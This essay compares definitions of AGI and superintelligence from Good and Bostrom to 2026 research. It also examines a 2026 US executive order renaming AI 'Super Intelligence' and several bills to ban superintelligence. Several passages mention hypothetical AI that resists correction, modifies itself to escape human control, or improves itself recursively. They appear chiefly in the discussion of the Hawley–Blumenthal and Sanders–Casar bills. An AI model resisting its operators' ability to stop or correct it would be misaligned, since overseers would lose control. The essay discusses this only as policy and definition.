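The strong agent is more capable but the weak agent is more general. If we know how hard a task is, we can predict whether the weak agent will solve it, but for the strong agent we also need to know the field. A young child is somewhat like the weak agent, and AlphaFold is an extreme version of the strong one. Carlsen's losses to computers show that human capability at chess is limited, but they aren't evidence against human generality.

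The method requires a scale of difficulty, however, and the scale may favour whoever supplies it. If we grade tasks by how hard people find them, people will tend to look general, because their successes will cluster at the easy end, while machines will look erratic. Goldfeder and colleagues mention Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for us and hard for computers while chess is the reverse. If we graded tasks by how hard they were for a robot, human beings might look erratic instead. So part of the unevenness we see in AI systems may come from grading tasks by human difficulty. The unevenness still matters, because people who hand over work to a machine need to know where it will fail.

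### General over which tasks?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning until we name four things: a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. He therefore considers the claim that a machine is general regardless of the tasks undefined rather than false. He finds "human-level" unsatisfactory because people differ greatly and the phrase comes with no standard set of tasks or resources.

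If μ is the distribution of tasks, Π is the agent's performance and B is the budget, one of Majumdar's measures of generality is the expected performance of agent A,

G(A) = average of Π(task, A, B) over tasks drawn from μ.

He also defines a stricter version, the highest level of performance that the agent reaches on all but a small fraction δ of tasks. An agent that scores 1 on 90 per cent of tasks and 0 on the rest has an average of 0.9. On the stricter measure, it scores 1 if δ is 0.1 but 0 if δ is 0.05. Two people who agree about everything the agent does may therefore still disagree about whether it is general.

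Majumdar also argues that tiny changes in the distribution of tasks can make a system stop counting as an AGI. If we replace 1 per cent of the tasks with ones the agent can't do, its average performance falls by at most 0.01. The agent may drop just below the threshold for AGI, but it will be nearly as useful as before. If every task changes slightly, however, performance can collapse, as it did when researchers moved the paddle in Breakout by a few pixels. Only this second kind of fragility should change our view of what the agent can do.

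His main point is sound, and it resembles the problem with Legg and Hutter's reference machine. But it doesn't count against choosing a distribution of tasks openly. Hendrycks and colleagues nearly do this by listing their tasks and weights, though someone else could choose differently. The phrase "anything a human can do" doesn't specify how much each task should count or how much time the machine may take.

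### The claim that AGI already exists

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGIs because they had the key property, generality. As Morris and colleagues summarise the argument, these models could discuss a wide range of topics, perform many kinds of task, work in several languages and learn a new task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough, because a model that writes programs and does mathematics but often gets them wrong is not yet general in a useful sense. On their grid it would be an Emerging AGI, so the two sides could agree about the models and disagree only about which level should be called AGI.

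In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current models already have general intelligence at the human level. They thought we should judge machines the same way we judge other people. We credit people with general intelligence because of what they can do across many subjects, without expecting perfection or mastery of everything.

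This is a strong argument against rejecting a machine for a single gap. No person is an expert in every field, and a person can lack one of the ten abilities altogether, as the blind mathematician does. The argument also counts against tests that require a machine to be above the median at everything.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the conclusion, which they attribute to confusion over the term, and argue that language alone is not sufficient for intelligence. They cite the "coffee test" of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. A language model without a body can't do this, but neither Morris and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues require physical skills, and we would not call a paralysed person unintelligent for failing the test. The test is more useful as an example of coping with an unfamiliar place, which a machine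 could also do through a screen.

The memory results are harder to dismiss. Hendrycks and colleagues published GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories only four months before the comment appeared, and this gap affects nearly everything a person does over more than a day. An employee who forgot each evening what she had learned could be brilliant in conversation but could not learn a job. She would still have general intelligence, and perhaps the models do too, if the term means having a wide range of abilities at one moment. But Goertzel and Pennachin had in mind the ability to keep learning in new environments, and by that definition a model without lasting memory or a good substitute falls short.

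## Definitions of superintelligence from 1965 to 2026

People who disagree about whether AGI already exists mostly disagree about how much a machine can lack and still be generally intelligent. A definition of superintelligence must also specify whom a machine has to outperform, in which fields, and by how much. The best-known definitions use similar words but differ on these points.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

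The statistician I. J. Good wrote the earliest of these definitions in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), although he used the term "ultraintelligent" rather than "superintelligent". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

This is a demanding standard. The machine must surpass people by a wide margin ("far") in every intellectual activity ("all"). "Any man however clever" means it must beat the best person at each activity, including the world chess champion at chess and the best living novelist at writing novels. But Good's wording only requires it to outdo individuals, not a laboratory or a company. It is unclear whether "intellectual activities" include telling a joke or calming an angry customer.

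Good follows his definition immediately with a forecast, and organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reproduces both. He argues that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". Writers often quote the definition and the forecast together, so readers can easily take the explosion as part of what the word means.

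### Bostrom in 1998 and 2014

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone to make "superintelligence" the usual term. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He named three of these fields: social skills, creativity in science, and wisdom of a general kind. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he defined it as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*).

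Both versions of Bostrom's definition allow a few exceptions, which Good's did not. The 1998 version lists three fields that can't be among the exceptions, while the 2014 version lists none and adds "of interest" without saying whose interest counts. The later version also replaces "the best human brains" with "humans". Taken literally, it might cover a machine that was far better than ordinary people at everything but no better than specialists. The 1998 wording clearly rules this out, and Bostrom probably did not intend the 2014 wording to allow it.

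Bostrom also changed how he treated groups. In 1998 he denied that companies and the scientific community were superintelligences, although they can do things that no individual can. He argued that they are not intellects and that in many ways they perform worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. But he allowed that a network of computers could qualify.

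The 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence, which it calls speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Existing companies don't qualify because they are current cognitive systems themselves, but a much better organised group might. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains quality superintelligence as the ability to carry out intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, though not necessarily to do better or faster what humans can already do.

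The forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet, which a person working at ten times normal speed would find ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find only slightly sooner than one. A collective does better when people can divide a task into parts and work on them separately. Bostrom argues that each form could create the others, so all of them could eventually accomplish the same things.

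### Better than a research field

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard in the November 2026 version of *From AGI to ASI*, which defines artificial superintelligence as a general intelligence that exceeds large collectives of human experts in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. Such a system would reliably outperform, for example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and culture available in 2010.

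With 20,000 experts, the human effort comes to 200,000 working years on one problem. Genewein and colleagues compare this with an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, though in their summary they mention only thousands of experts and a period of years. The experts could come from anywhere in the world. If one person would do better alone than any team, the machine has to beat that person. Adding people to the pool can therefore raise the standard but not lower it.

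They set the standard this high partly because the difference between an individual and a group is unclear for machines. A person can't be copied, but a single AI system might run as millions of instances that share what they learn. If we compared the system with an individual, we would first have to decide whether it was one machine or a million. A system that outperforms the best human groups counts as superintelligent either way.

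We don't know how much harder it is to beat 20,000 experts than to beat one, because research output doesn't grow in proportion to the number of researchers. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claims, from a personal count of important advances, that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. If this happened because large groups are badly organised, then the word "well-coordinated" makes the standard much harder to meet, since no research field is organised that well. Other commenters think earlier scientists made the easy discoveries first, in which case better coordination would help less.

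Genewein and colleagues also expect a large gap between AGI and superintelligence on Legg and Hutter's universal measure. They say they are not using the score literally, and they don't set a threshold, because they regard intelligence as a continuum that ends with AIXI. Their standard is therefore more of an illustration than a test, and nobody could carry it out, since that would mean assembling the 20,000 experts, taking away everything invented since 2010 and waiting ten years for the result.

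### What each definition adds to general intelligence

A definition of superintelligence can go beyond general intelligence by requiring better performance, competence in more fields, or success against stronger opponents. It might also include a prediction about what the machine will do.

| Definition | How far ahead | In which fields | Ahead of whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Far | All intellectual activities | Any individual |
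| Bostrom, 1998 | Much smarter | Practically every field, including three he names | The best human brains |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Greatly | Virtually all domains of interest | Humans |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Any margin | Most cognitive tasks | Every individual |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Reliably ahead | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts |

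None of these definitions includes a prediction, if we separate Good's definition from the argument that follows it. The last column of the table changes the most between 1965 and 2026. Legg's use of "super intelligent" for AIXI doesn't fit in the table because it doesn't compare AIXI with people.

Greater breadth alone would not meet any of these definitions. A machine that was exactly as good as a leading expert in every field, and better in none, would in one sense be plainly superhuman, because no human has ever been like this. Genewein and colleagues grant that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they place it between AGI and their own standard. It would fail Good's definition in every field, because it would not surpass the best person in any of them.

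The definitions also differ in how much learning they require. If "every field" means the fields that exist today, a machine could satisfy Bostrom's wording with skills it already had and still be slow to learn new ones. Good's definition seems to exclude such a machine, because learning an unfamiliar subject is an intellectual activity.

### Does self-improvement follow?

Good bases his forecast on the machine's ability to design other machines. Because it surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, it can design machines better than any person can. The best machine that people have designed is presumably the ultraintelligent machine itself, so if it can do better than its designers, it can design a machine better than itself. Its successor can do the same.

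A weakness in this argument is that people build AI systems in large teams. A machine might be a better designer than each member of a team of a thousand but worse than the whole team, in which case it might not improve on what the team built. Good could answer that we would run a thousand copies of the machine. This is a strong reply, but it requires enough computers and copies that work well together, and the definition guarantees neither.

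The standard set by Genewein and colleagues concerns groups, but it doesn't entirely remove the difficulty. They note that their imaginary experts couldn't build a superintelligence first and let it solve the problem. A machine could therefore outperform those experts without being able to improve on the work of its own makers, who had later technology than the experts did.

The size of each improvement matters too. Suppose the first redesign raises a machine's score by 10 points and every later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain is

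10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20

points, however many times the machines redesign themselves. If each redesign instead raises the score by 10 per cent, the score doubles about every seven redesigns and has no limit. Either could be true of a machine that satisfies Good's definition, so "unquestionably" is too strong. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that intelligence can grow exponentially only if it can be ranked on a single scale. Good's forecast could survive this objection if the relevant quantity were skill at designing machines, which is easier to imagine as a single scale.

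Genewein and colleagues list several things that might slow an intelligence explosion. Even fully automated researchers would need time and energy to train models and run experiments, and systems that learn from their own output often stop improving. Genewein and colleagues treat self-improvement as one of four ways AGI might develop into superintelligence, along with larger models, new methods and groups of cooperating agents. In their account, self-improvement may happen before superintelligence, whereas in Good's it happens afterwards.

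The forecast that a superintelligence would improve itself doesn't belong in the definition. If we included it, it would be true by definition, and we would learn nothing from it about any actual machine. We would also have to exclude a machine that was far better than everyone at everything but whose owners refused to let it work on its own design. It is more useful to define superintelligence by ability and then ask what would follow. Bostrom (1998) does this in *FAQ*, where he repeats the claim about the last invention as a consequence of superintelligence.

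### Eight fields out of ten

Suppose we divide intellectual work into ten fields, and a machine beats the best individual expert in eight of them: mathematics, physics, biology, medicine, engineering, programming, law and history. The other two are drawing, where it is about as good as the median adult, and social skills, where it is worse.

| Definition | Is it superintelligent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
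| Good | No | Many people draw better or have better social skills |
| Bostrom, 1998 | No | Social skills are among the fields he names |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Probably not | Eight in ten is hardly "virtually all", unless the other two fields are not "of interest" |
| Bostrom's quality form | Possibly | It may do things in mathematics or biology that no human can |
| Morris and colleagues | Possibly | Eight in ten is "most", though they expected to require a very high share |
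| Genewein and colleagues | No | It has beaten only individuals, and only in eight fields |

Whether the machine is a quality superintelligence depends on how that form relates to the general definition. If quality superintelligence is one kind of superintelligence, the machine must also be ahead of people in virtually all domains, and it probably isn't. But the description in *Superintelligence 5* concerns tasks that people can't do, and allows the machine to be no better than people at the tasks they can do. *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, defines this form as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent", which doesn't settle whether the machine must be ahead in virtually all domains.

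Now suppose its makers improve the machine until it is far better than every individual in all ten fields. It then meets the definitions of Good, Bostrom, and Morris and colleagues. It may still fail the standard set by Genewein and colleagues, because a machine can be better than every individual biologist and still achieve less in ten years than 20,000 biologists do.

Suppose instead that its makers improve the machine only in the eight fields other than drawing and social skills, until it outperforms whole research communities in those eight. It still fails under Good's definition and Bostrom's of 1998, and falls short of "virtually all" in the other two. Yet it would probably change the world much more than the machine that was only better than any individual in all ten fields. A government worried about new weapons, or hoping for new medicines, would have little reason to wait for the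 machine to get better at drawing. A machine meets these definitions by outperforming people in all or virtually all fields, so the machines that qualify aren't necessarily the most powerful ones.

### How many exceptions, and from which list?

Neither "virtually all" nor "practically every" has a stated threshold. If there are ten equally important fields, any threshold above 90 per cent requires all ten. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the original machine would qualify despite its poor social skills.

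The result also depends on how we divide the fields. If we split each of the machine's eight strong fields into five (mathematics into algebra, geometry and so on), it is ahead in 40 of 42 fields, or 95 per cent. If we instead split each of the two weak fields into five, it is ahead in 8 of 18, or 44 per cent. Both lists describe the same abilities, so a percentage means little until someone chooses a list and decides how much each field counts.

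Good's definition requires the machine to win in every field, which avoids arguments about percentages but makes the standard depend heavily on how many fields are listed. Suppose a machine has a 95 per cent chance of beating the best person in any given field, independently of its results in the others. The chance that it wins in all of them is about 60 per cent for ten fields but only 0.6 per cent for a hundred. Real abilities aren't independent, so the chance would fall less steeply, but a long enough list will nearly always include something the machine does badly.

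The list can also grow as people's interests change. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the list to tasks of "current and future human interest". This rules out many pointless tasks, but we can't test a machine today on tasks that will first interest people in fifty years. A machine that can learn those tasks would do well on them once they arise. For these future tasks, calling a machine superintelligent is a claim about how it would perform in new environments.

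### People with better tools

Good and Bostrom don't say what tools the human competitors may use. A mathematician with a computer can do far more than one with a pencil. Education and the books left by earlier generations also make people more capable. Genewein and colleagues point out that any definition by comparison with people therefore sets a standard that changes over time.

Suppose a machine performs twice as well as the best people using 2026 tools, and that new tools improve their results by 10 per cent a year. If the machine stays the same, people will catch up in a little over seven years. The machine would then no longer be superintelligent, although it could still do everything it did before.

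Genewein and colleagues observe that, with enough time and people, a group of experts might always match a superintelligence by building one and giving it the task. They therefore limit the group to 2010 technology and give it enough time and people for an enormous project, but not enough to build a superintelligence first.

Another test would be whether people have anything left to contribute, whatever tools they use. This is perhaps too strict. For some years after Deep Blue beat the world champion, a good chess player working with a computer could do better than the computer alone, even though the computer already played better than nearly everyone.

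However, a fixed date means the experts have to do without later inventions that the machine may use, so part of its advantage might come from better tools. An ordinary person with a current chess program would probably beat a team of grandmasters with the programs of 2010, but nobody would call that person superintelligent. The result also becomes less informative as time passes. By 2040, a machine could satisfy the definition by being far better than any group using the technology of 2010, and still be worse than an ordinary company with up-to-date AI.

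### A fast copy of an ordinary mind

Suppose someone copies the mind of a median adult into a computer and runs it a thousand times faster. It could do ten years of thinking in less than four days. In his FAQ of 1998, Bostrom calls this "weak" superintelligence. "Strong" superintelligence would also be qualitatively better than a human brain. He gives the example of a dog's brain, which would not become equivalent to a human one at any speed. (In a passage from the 2014 book that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, "strong superintelligence" means something else, namely an intelligence vastly greater than all of humanity's put together.)

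The fast copy might not qualify even as weak superintelligence under Bostrom's general definition. It would take 3.6 seconds to solve a problem that would take its original an hour, but speed alone wouldn't help it with a problem the original could never solve. Under a short time limit, it would therefore beat the best experts at anything an ordinary person can do slowly, such as checking a long contract, though it would be no better than the original without a time limit.

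But the copy could spend its extra time studying. After one year it would have had a thousand years to learn mathematics, law and medicine, and it might become an expert in all of them if it could remember what it learned and stay sane. To judge this, we would need to know how much an ordinary person could achieve with unlimited time, and nobody knows that. Most people who never become great mathematicians are limited by ability or interest rather than time.

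Some readers of Bostrom doubt that speed and quality really differ. With enough time and paper, a person could carry out by hand every step of any computer program, including a superintelligent one, so perhaps machines can surpass people only in speed. But a large language model needs about a trillion steps to produce a few characters, which would take a person about 32,000 years at one step per second. A difference in speed this large is, in practice, a difference in what people can do. Like the person in Searle's Chinese room, the person would also be following rules without learning anything about the subject. Bostrom himself says that the distinction between speed and quality may not be clear-cut.

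The fast copy is easier to judge by the standard of Genewein and colleagues. Their experts put in 200,000 years of work over ten years, so a mind running a thousand times faster than a person would need 200 years to do as much. To finish in ten years, it would have to run 20,000 times faster than a person. Even then, it would match the experts only in hours worked, because it started with the abilities of a median adult rather than an expert.

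### The objection that intelligence has many dimensions

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence "is not a single dimension", so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. In the full essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, he challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale. Nobody has a scientific way to do this. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but some of its other abilities are much weaker than ours.

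*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, accepts that intelligence may have many dimensions but denies that this makes comparison meaningless. A centre fielder in baseball has to run, throw, judge pitches and hit the ball. These are different skills, but every professional centre fielder is better at all of them than the post's writer, and is therefore better at the job.

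The reply is easy to state mathematically. Suppose a machine's scores in n fields are x₁ to xₙ, a person's are y₁ to yₙ, and xᵢ > yᵢ for every i. Then

Σ wᵢxᵢ > Σ wᵢyᵢ

for any positive weights wᵢ. We don't have to decide how much drawing counts compared with law, because every possible decision gives the same result. *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* quotes a parody that applies Kelly's reasoning to size. The parody argues that no machine could reach "human-level largeness", because we can't say whether this means height, weight or volume. But a bus is larger than a person in all three, so we don't have to choose.

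The reply refutes the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but it doesn't show that any machine will ever surpass humans on every dimension. Kelly also argues that none will. He writes that engineers can't make one device best at everything because improving it in one way makes it worse in another. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class outdo people at every physical task he considers, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does.

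This is a better argument, but it proves less than Kelly needs. A general-purpose machine may always be worse than specialised machines at their own tasks, but to be superintelligent it only has to be better than people. It could lose every chess game to a dedicated program and still beat every human player. People also face trade-offs, some of them biological. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that these trade-offs don't limit artificial minds in the same way. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food, while the builders of a data centre can add more processors.

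However, the reply about the centre fielder doesn't help when a machine is better than a person at some skills and worse at others. A commenter on the Princeton post points out that we know the component skills of playing centre field much better than those of intelligence. Even with a complete list of skills, the mathematical argument works only if the machine is ahead on every one, because if it is behind on any, some choice of weights ranks the person higher.

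In the ten-field example, suppose the machine scores 100 in each of its eight strong fields, 50 in drawing and 20 in social skills, while a median adult scores 50 in every field. With equal weights, the machine averages 87 and the adult 50. If we give social skills more weight and divide the rest equally among the other nine fields, the adult scores higher once social skills carry about 60 per cent of the total. That weighting would be reasonable for choosing someone to look after a child, but odd for choosing a physicist.

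Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and propose giving up the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They argue that for any plausible formula that combines a system's abilities into one score, another formula is about as plausible and gives a very different result. They expect AI to remain "strange intelligence", far above us in some ways and below us in others, as long as machines work differently from brains.

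No single score is uniquely correct, but nearly every sensible set of weights puts the machine in the example ahead of a median adult. Comparisons become doubtful mainly when two systems have very different strengths, or when one weakness, such as a lack of lasting memory, prevents a system from using its other abilities.

Performance can also be uneven within a field. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe image classifiers that recognise objects under a huge range of conditions but fail on pictures that look clear to people. They compare these failures with optical illusions, which we don't take as proof that people lack general intelligence. A medical system might make better diagnoses than any doctor on average, yet sometimes miss something that a student would notice. We could say that it beats the best expert in medicine, or divide medicine into common and unusual cases and say that it beats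 the best expert only in the common ones. For a patient with an unusual illness, the system's accuracy on unusual cases matters more than its average over all patients.

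## Superintelligence in an American executive order, in bills and in a public statement

Researchers can leave "virtually all fields" vague because their definitions have no legal consequences, but somebody has to decide which systems a law covers. On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, which they think nobody should build. Six days later, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term for all artificial intelligence, including systems that had been in use for years.

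### What agencies must write

Trump's executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Under the order, the executive branch also "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting". Agencies may leave older regulations, contracts and grants as they are, and the order cannot change the wording of a statute. The full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

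The order places no duties on private companies and carries no penalties, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). But on 8 October, Trump posted that the White House considers anyone who uses the old term to be "THE ENEMY", though he named no punishment.

Agencies have mostly complied. 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Atlantic, reports that the departments of Energy, Labor and Homeland Security rewrote their websites, though traces of the old name remain. The Pentagon renamed its office for digital technology and artificial intelligence, but Trump still sometimes says "AI".

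### Everything that was already AI

For now, "Super Intelligence" in the order has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in an existing section of federal law, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* reproduces. That section covers any "machine-based system" that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives people have defined. The system must perceive its environment, automatically turn its perceptions into models, and use the models to work out options.

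The network that learned to play Breakout seems to meet this definition. It took in the picture on the screen, pursued a score that people had chosen, and made decisions that affected a virtual environment. It would therefore count as super intelligence under the order, although it failed when researchers raised the paddle by a few pixels. A film recommender or a modern spam filter probably qualifies too. An official can apply the definition using only a description of what a system does, without measuring how well it does it, in how many fields, or compared with whom.

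The definition might even exclude some machines that researchers would call superintelligent. It requires objectives to be "human-defined", so it arguably doesn't cover a machine that outdid everyone at everything but pursued only its own goals.

On the day he signed the order, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Arnold & Porter, these include internal controls to keep models from hacking other systems, and outside auditors to check that the controls work. The signatories call on every company that trains and deploys "frontier models", meaning the most advanced models, to adopt the commitments. They presumably did not intend them to cover simple systems such as spam filters. The order and the accord therefore use "Super Intelligence" for different things, and the accord uses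 "frontier models" to specify which companies should act.

### The case for the new name

Trump's order justifies the name by saying that the best current systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and help people achieve things that used to be impossible in science, medicine and nearly every other field. A White House fact sheet, published in Russian translation in 1news.az's *Белый дом*, adds that "artificial intelligence" suggests mere imitation and that the new name will keep agencies focused on extending the technology's uses for the benefit of Americans.

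This has some merit. "Artificial" describes where a system came from, not what it can do. Words can also change meaning without doing harm, as "flying" did when people extended it to aeroplanes, an example Legg borrowed from Newcomb. And since the order borrows an existing definition, an agency that calls its spam filter super intelligence isn't claiming that the filter is more intelligent than people.

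But the argument is about frontier systems, and the order applies the name to all systems. If GPT-6 Astra deserves a new name because it does more than imitate people, that doesn't justify giving the name to the Breakout player. The argument also compares people who have the technology with people who don't, and by that standard microscopes would have qualified centuries ago. "Superintelligence", in Good's sense or Bostrom's, compares the machine itself with people.

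Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explanation for readers of Defense One, describes the order's new term as "an existing term of art". This is the most serious objection, and the comparison with flying fails here. Many people already use "superintelligence" for a machine that doesn't exist yet, often to warn about it, whereas nobody was using "flying" for a further feat that aeroplanes could not yet perform. An official who has learned to call a chatbot super intelligence may read such a warning and not understand the concern.

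Hindustan Times reports that Trump also wanted to improve the technology's public image. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of people preferred stricter guardrails and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. A new name seems unlikely to win many of them over, because they were worried about electricity prices and jobs, which it would not affect.

### Companies, investors and Beijing

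Some technology executives have adopted the term. 72news.ru names Elon Musk and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, as supporters, and reports that Musk's SpaceXAI became SpaceXSI. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes Musk correcting himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event, but says it is unclear how far other leaders will follow. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the accord with "Super Intelligence" in its title, but still wrote about "AI development" and "frontier AI legislation" on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, which quotes him, describes his proposal as an attempt to slow the development of "superintelligence".

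On 28 November, after a Fox News presenter said "artificial intelligence", Trump announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would soon make his term mandatory. He praised its chairman, Paul Atkins, for liking "ACCURACY in language". The SEC regulates what companies tell investors. According to The Straits Times, the SEC could issue guidance or question companies about the wording of their filings, but a binding rule would probably require a formal process and a cost-benefit analysis. Companies could then sue, arguing that the government was compelling their speech. According to 72news.ru, an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the SEC could not force companies to use particular wording.

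IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* collects reactions to the announcement. Billy Binion, a reporter for Reason magazine, saw little difference between this and the language policing that people criticise progressives for. Former Republican congressman Adam Kinzinger said he would "immediately disregard" anything said by someone who backed the term.

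Besides the objections to compulsion and to the term's supporters, the SEC has reason to be cautious because the required wording could mislead investors, whom it is supposed to protect. An investor who knows the word from Bostrom might take "our super intelligence products" to mean that a company has machines far better than any human expert, even if the products only recommend films.

The American and Chinese governments don't agree on the word either. When they announced talks on the technology in September, Washington called them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

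### The definition that was due in November

The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of super intelligence for Congress to enact. No text seems to have become public by early December, but Kratsios may still have met the deadline. As Arnold & Porter point out, the order leaves open whether the proposal will be published.

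The order requires the proposal to "reflect" the capabilities that Trump gave as his reasons for the name, and to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one for artificial intelligence. A definition based on those reasons would be hard to apply. To test whether a system helps people do what was previously impossible, we could give two groups of chemists the same 50 problems and let only one group use the system. If that group solved 30 problems and the other solved 20, the system would be useful, but someone would still have to decide whether the extra ten had been impossible before or only slow to solve. The result might also depend on the chemists' experience, since a system can help beginners a lot and experts hardly at all.

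Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* predicts that the proposal will draw on a speech Kratsios gave to the United Nations Security Council in September. In it, he emphasised economic growth and scientific discovery, and argued against new international bodies that might hold back innovation. These are reasons to promote a technology, but they would not help an official decide whether a particular program was an example of that technology.

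The choice of definition could have practical effects because other laws rely on the current one. Mondaq mentions laws that authorise federal research and work on technical standards. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" in those laws with "super intelligence" and limited the new term to frontier models, a programme that paid for research on small medical models might unintentionally lose its legal basis. If Congress kept the old definition under the new name, the laws would cover the same systems as before.

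Only Congress can make either change, and the Democrats will control both houses from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The administration will therefore need Democratic votes for its definition. Even if every Democrat backed a ban, its supporters would have trouble overriding a presidential veto, which takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate.

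### Forbidding what nobody has built

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Good's and Bostrom's definitions and has the same gaps, since it doesn't specify how large a "significant" margin is or how many tasks count as "essentially all". These gaps matter less in a public appeal, because people can sign it without agreeing on exact thresholds.

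A bill from Sanders and Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) presents the bill as an attempt to ban one type of AI, while others were calling for a pause on the most advanced AI development generally.

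Supporters describe that type in two ways, which would require different evidence. Casar's summary, from November, is that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Common Dreams describes a ban on systems that can exceed human capabilities. A chess program exceeds human capabilities at chess but is easy to switch off, while a computer worm with hardly any intelligence can spread faster than people can remove it. To test capability, officials would compare a system with people over some list of tasks. To test control, they would have to find out whether its operators can stop and correct it, including when it has some reason to resist. The result of the control test might depend on the operators as much as on the model, because a laboratory with good security could control a system that a careless laboratory could not.

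The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, combines the two ideas. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work on its own for long periods towards broad objectives, that matches or exceeds human performance in most domains, and that might change itself in ways that escape human control. A system must have all of these features or be easy to modify so that it does. The standard of performance is low, since a machine that only equalled people in most domains would meet it. Morris and colleagues would call such a machine a general intelligence and place it well below superintelligence. The requirement about control makes the definition demanding, though people could easily disagree about whether a system "might" escape control in this way.

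A ban on *developing* superintelligence is also hard to apply, because developers can test a system only after building at least an early version. Suppose the law forbids any system that beats the best human at 95 or more of 100 listed tasks. A company's current model wins at 60. The company expects its next model to win at about 80, but sees a one-in-ten chance that it will reach 95. People could agree on the definition and still disagree about whether the company may begin training. The law would also have to specify how large a chance is acceptable and who estimates it.

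### GPT-6 Astra under the order and the bills

GPT-6 Astra shows how far apart these uses are.

| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Does GPT-6 Astra qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Anything that is AI under existing law | Yes |
| 2025 statement | Significantly better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Not on present evidence |
| Sanders–Casar ban, as Casar sums it up | Too powerful for humans to control | Disputable |
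| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Autonomous, at least equal to humans in most domains, and possibly able to escape control by changing itself | Disputable |

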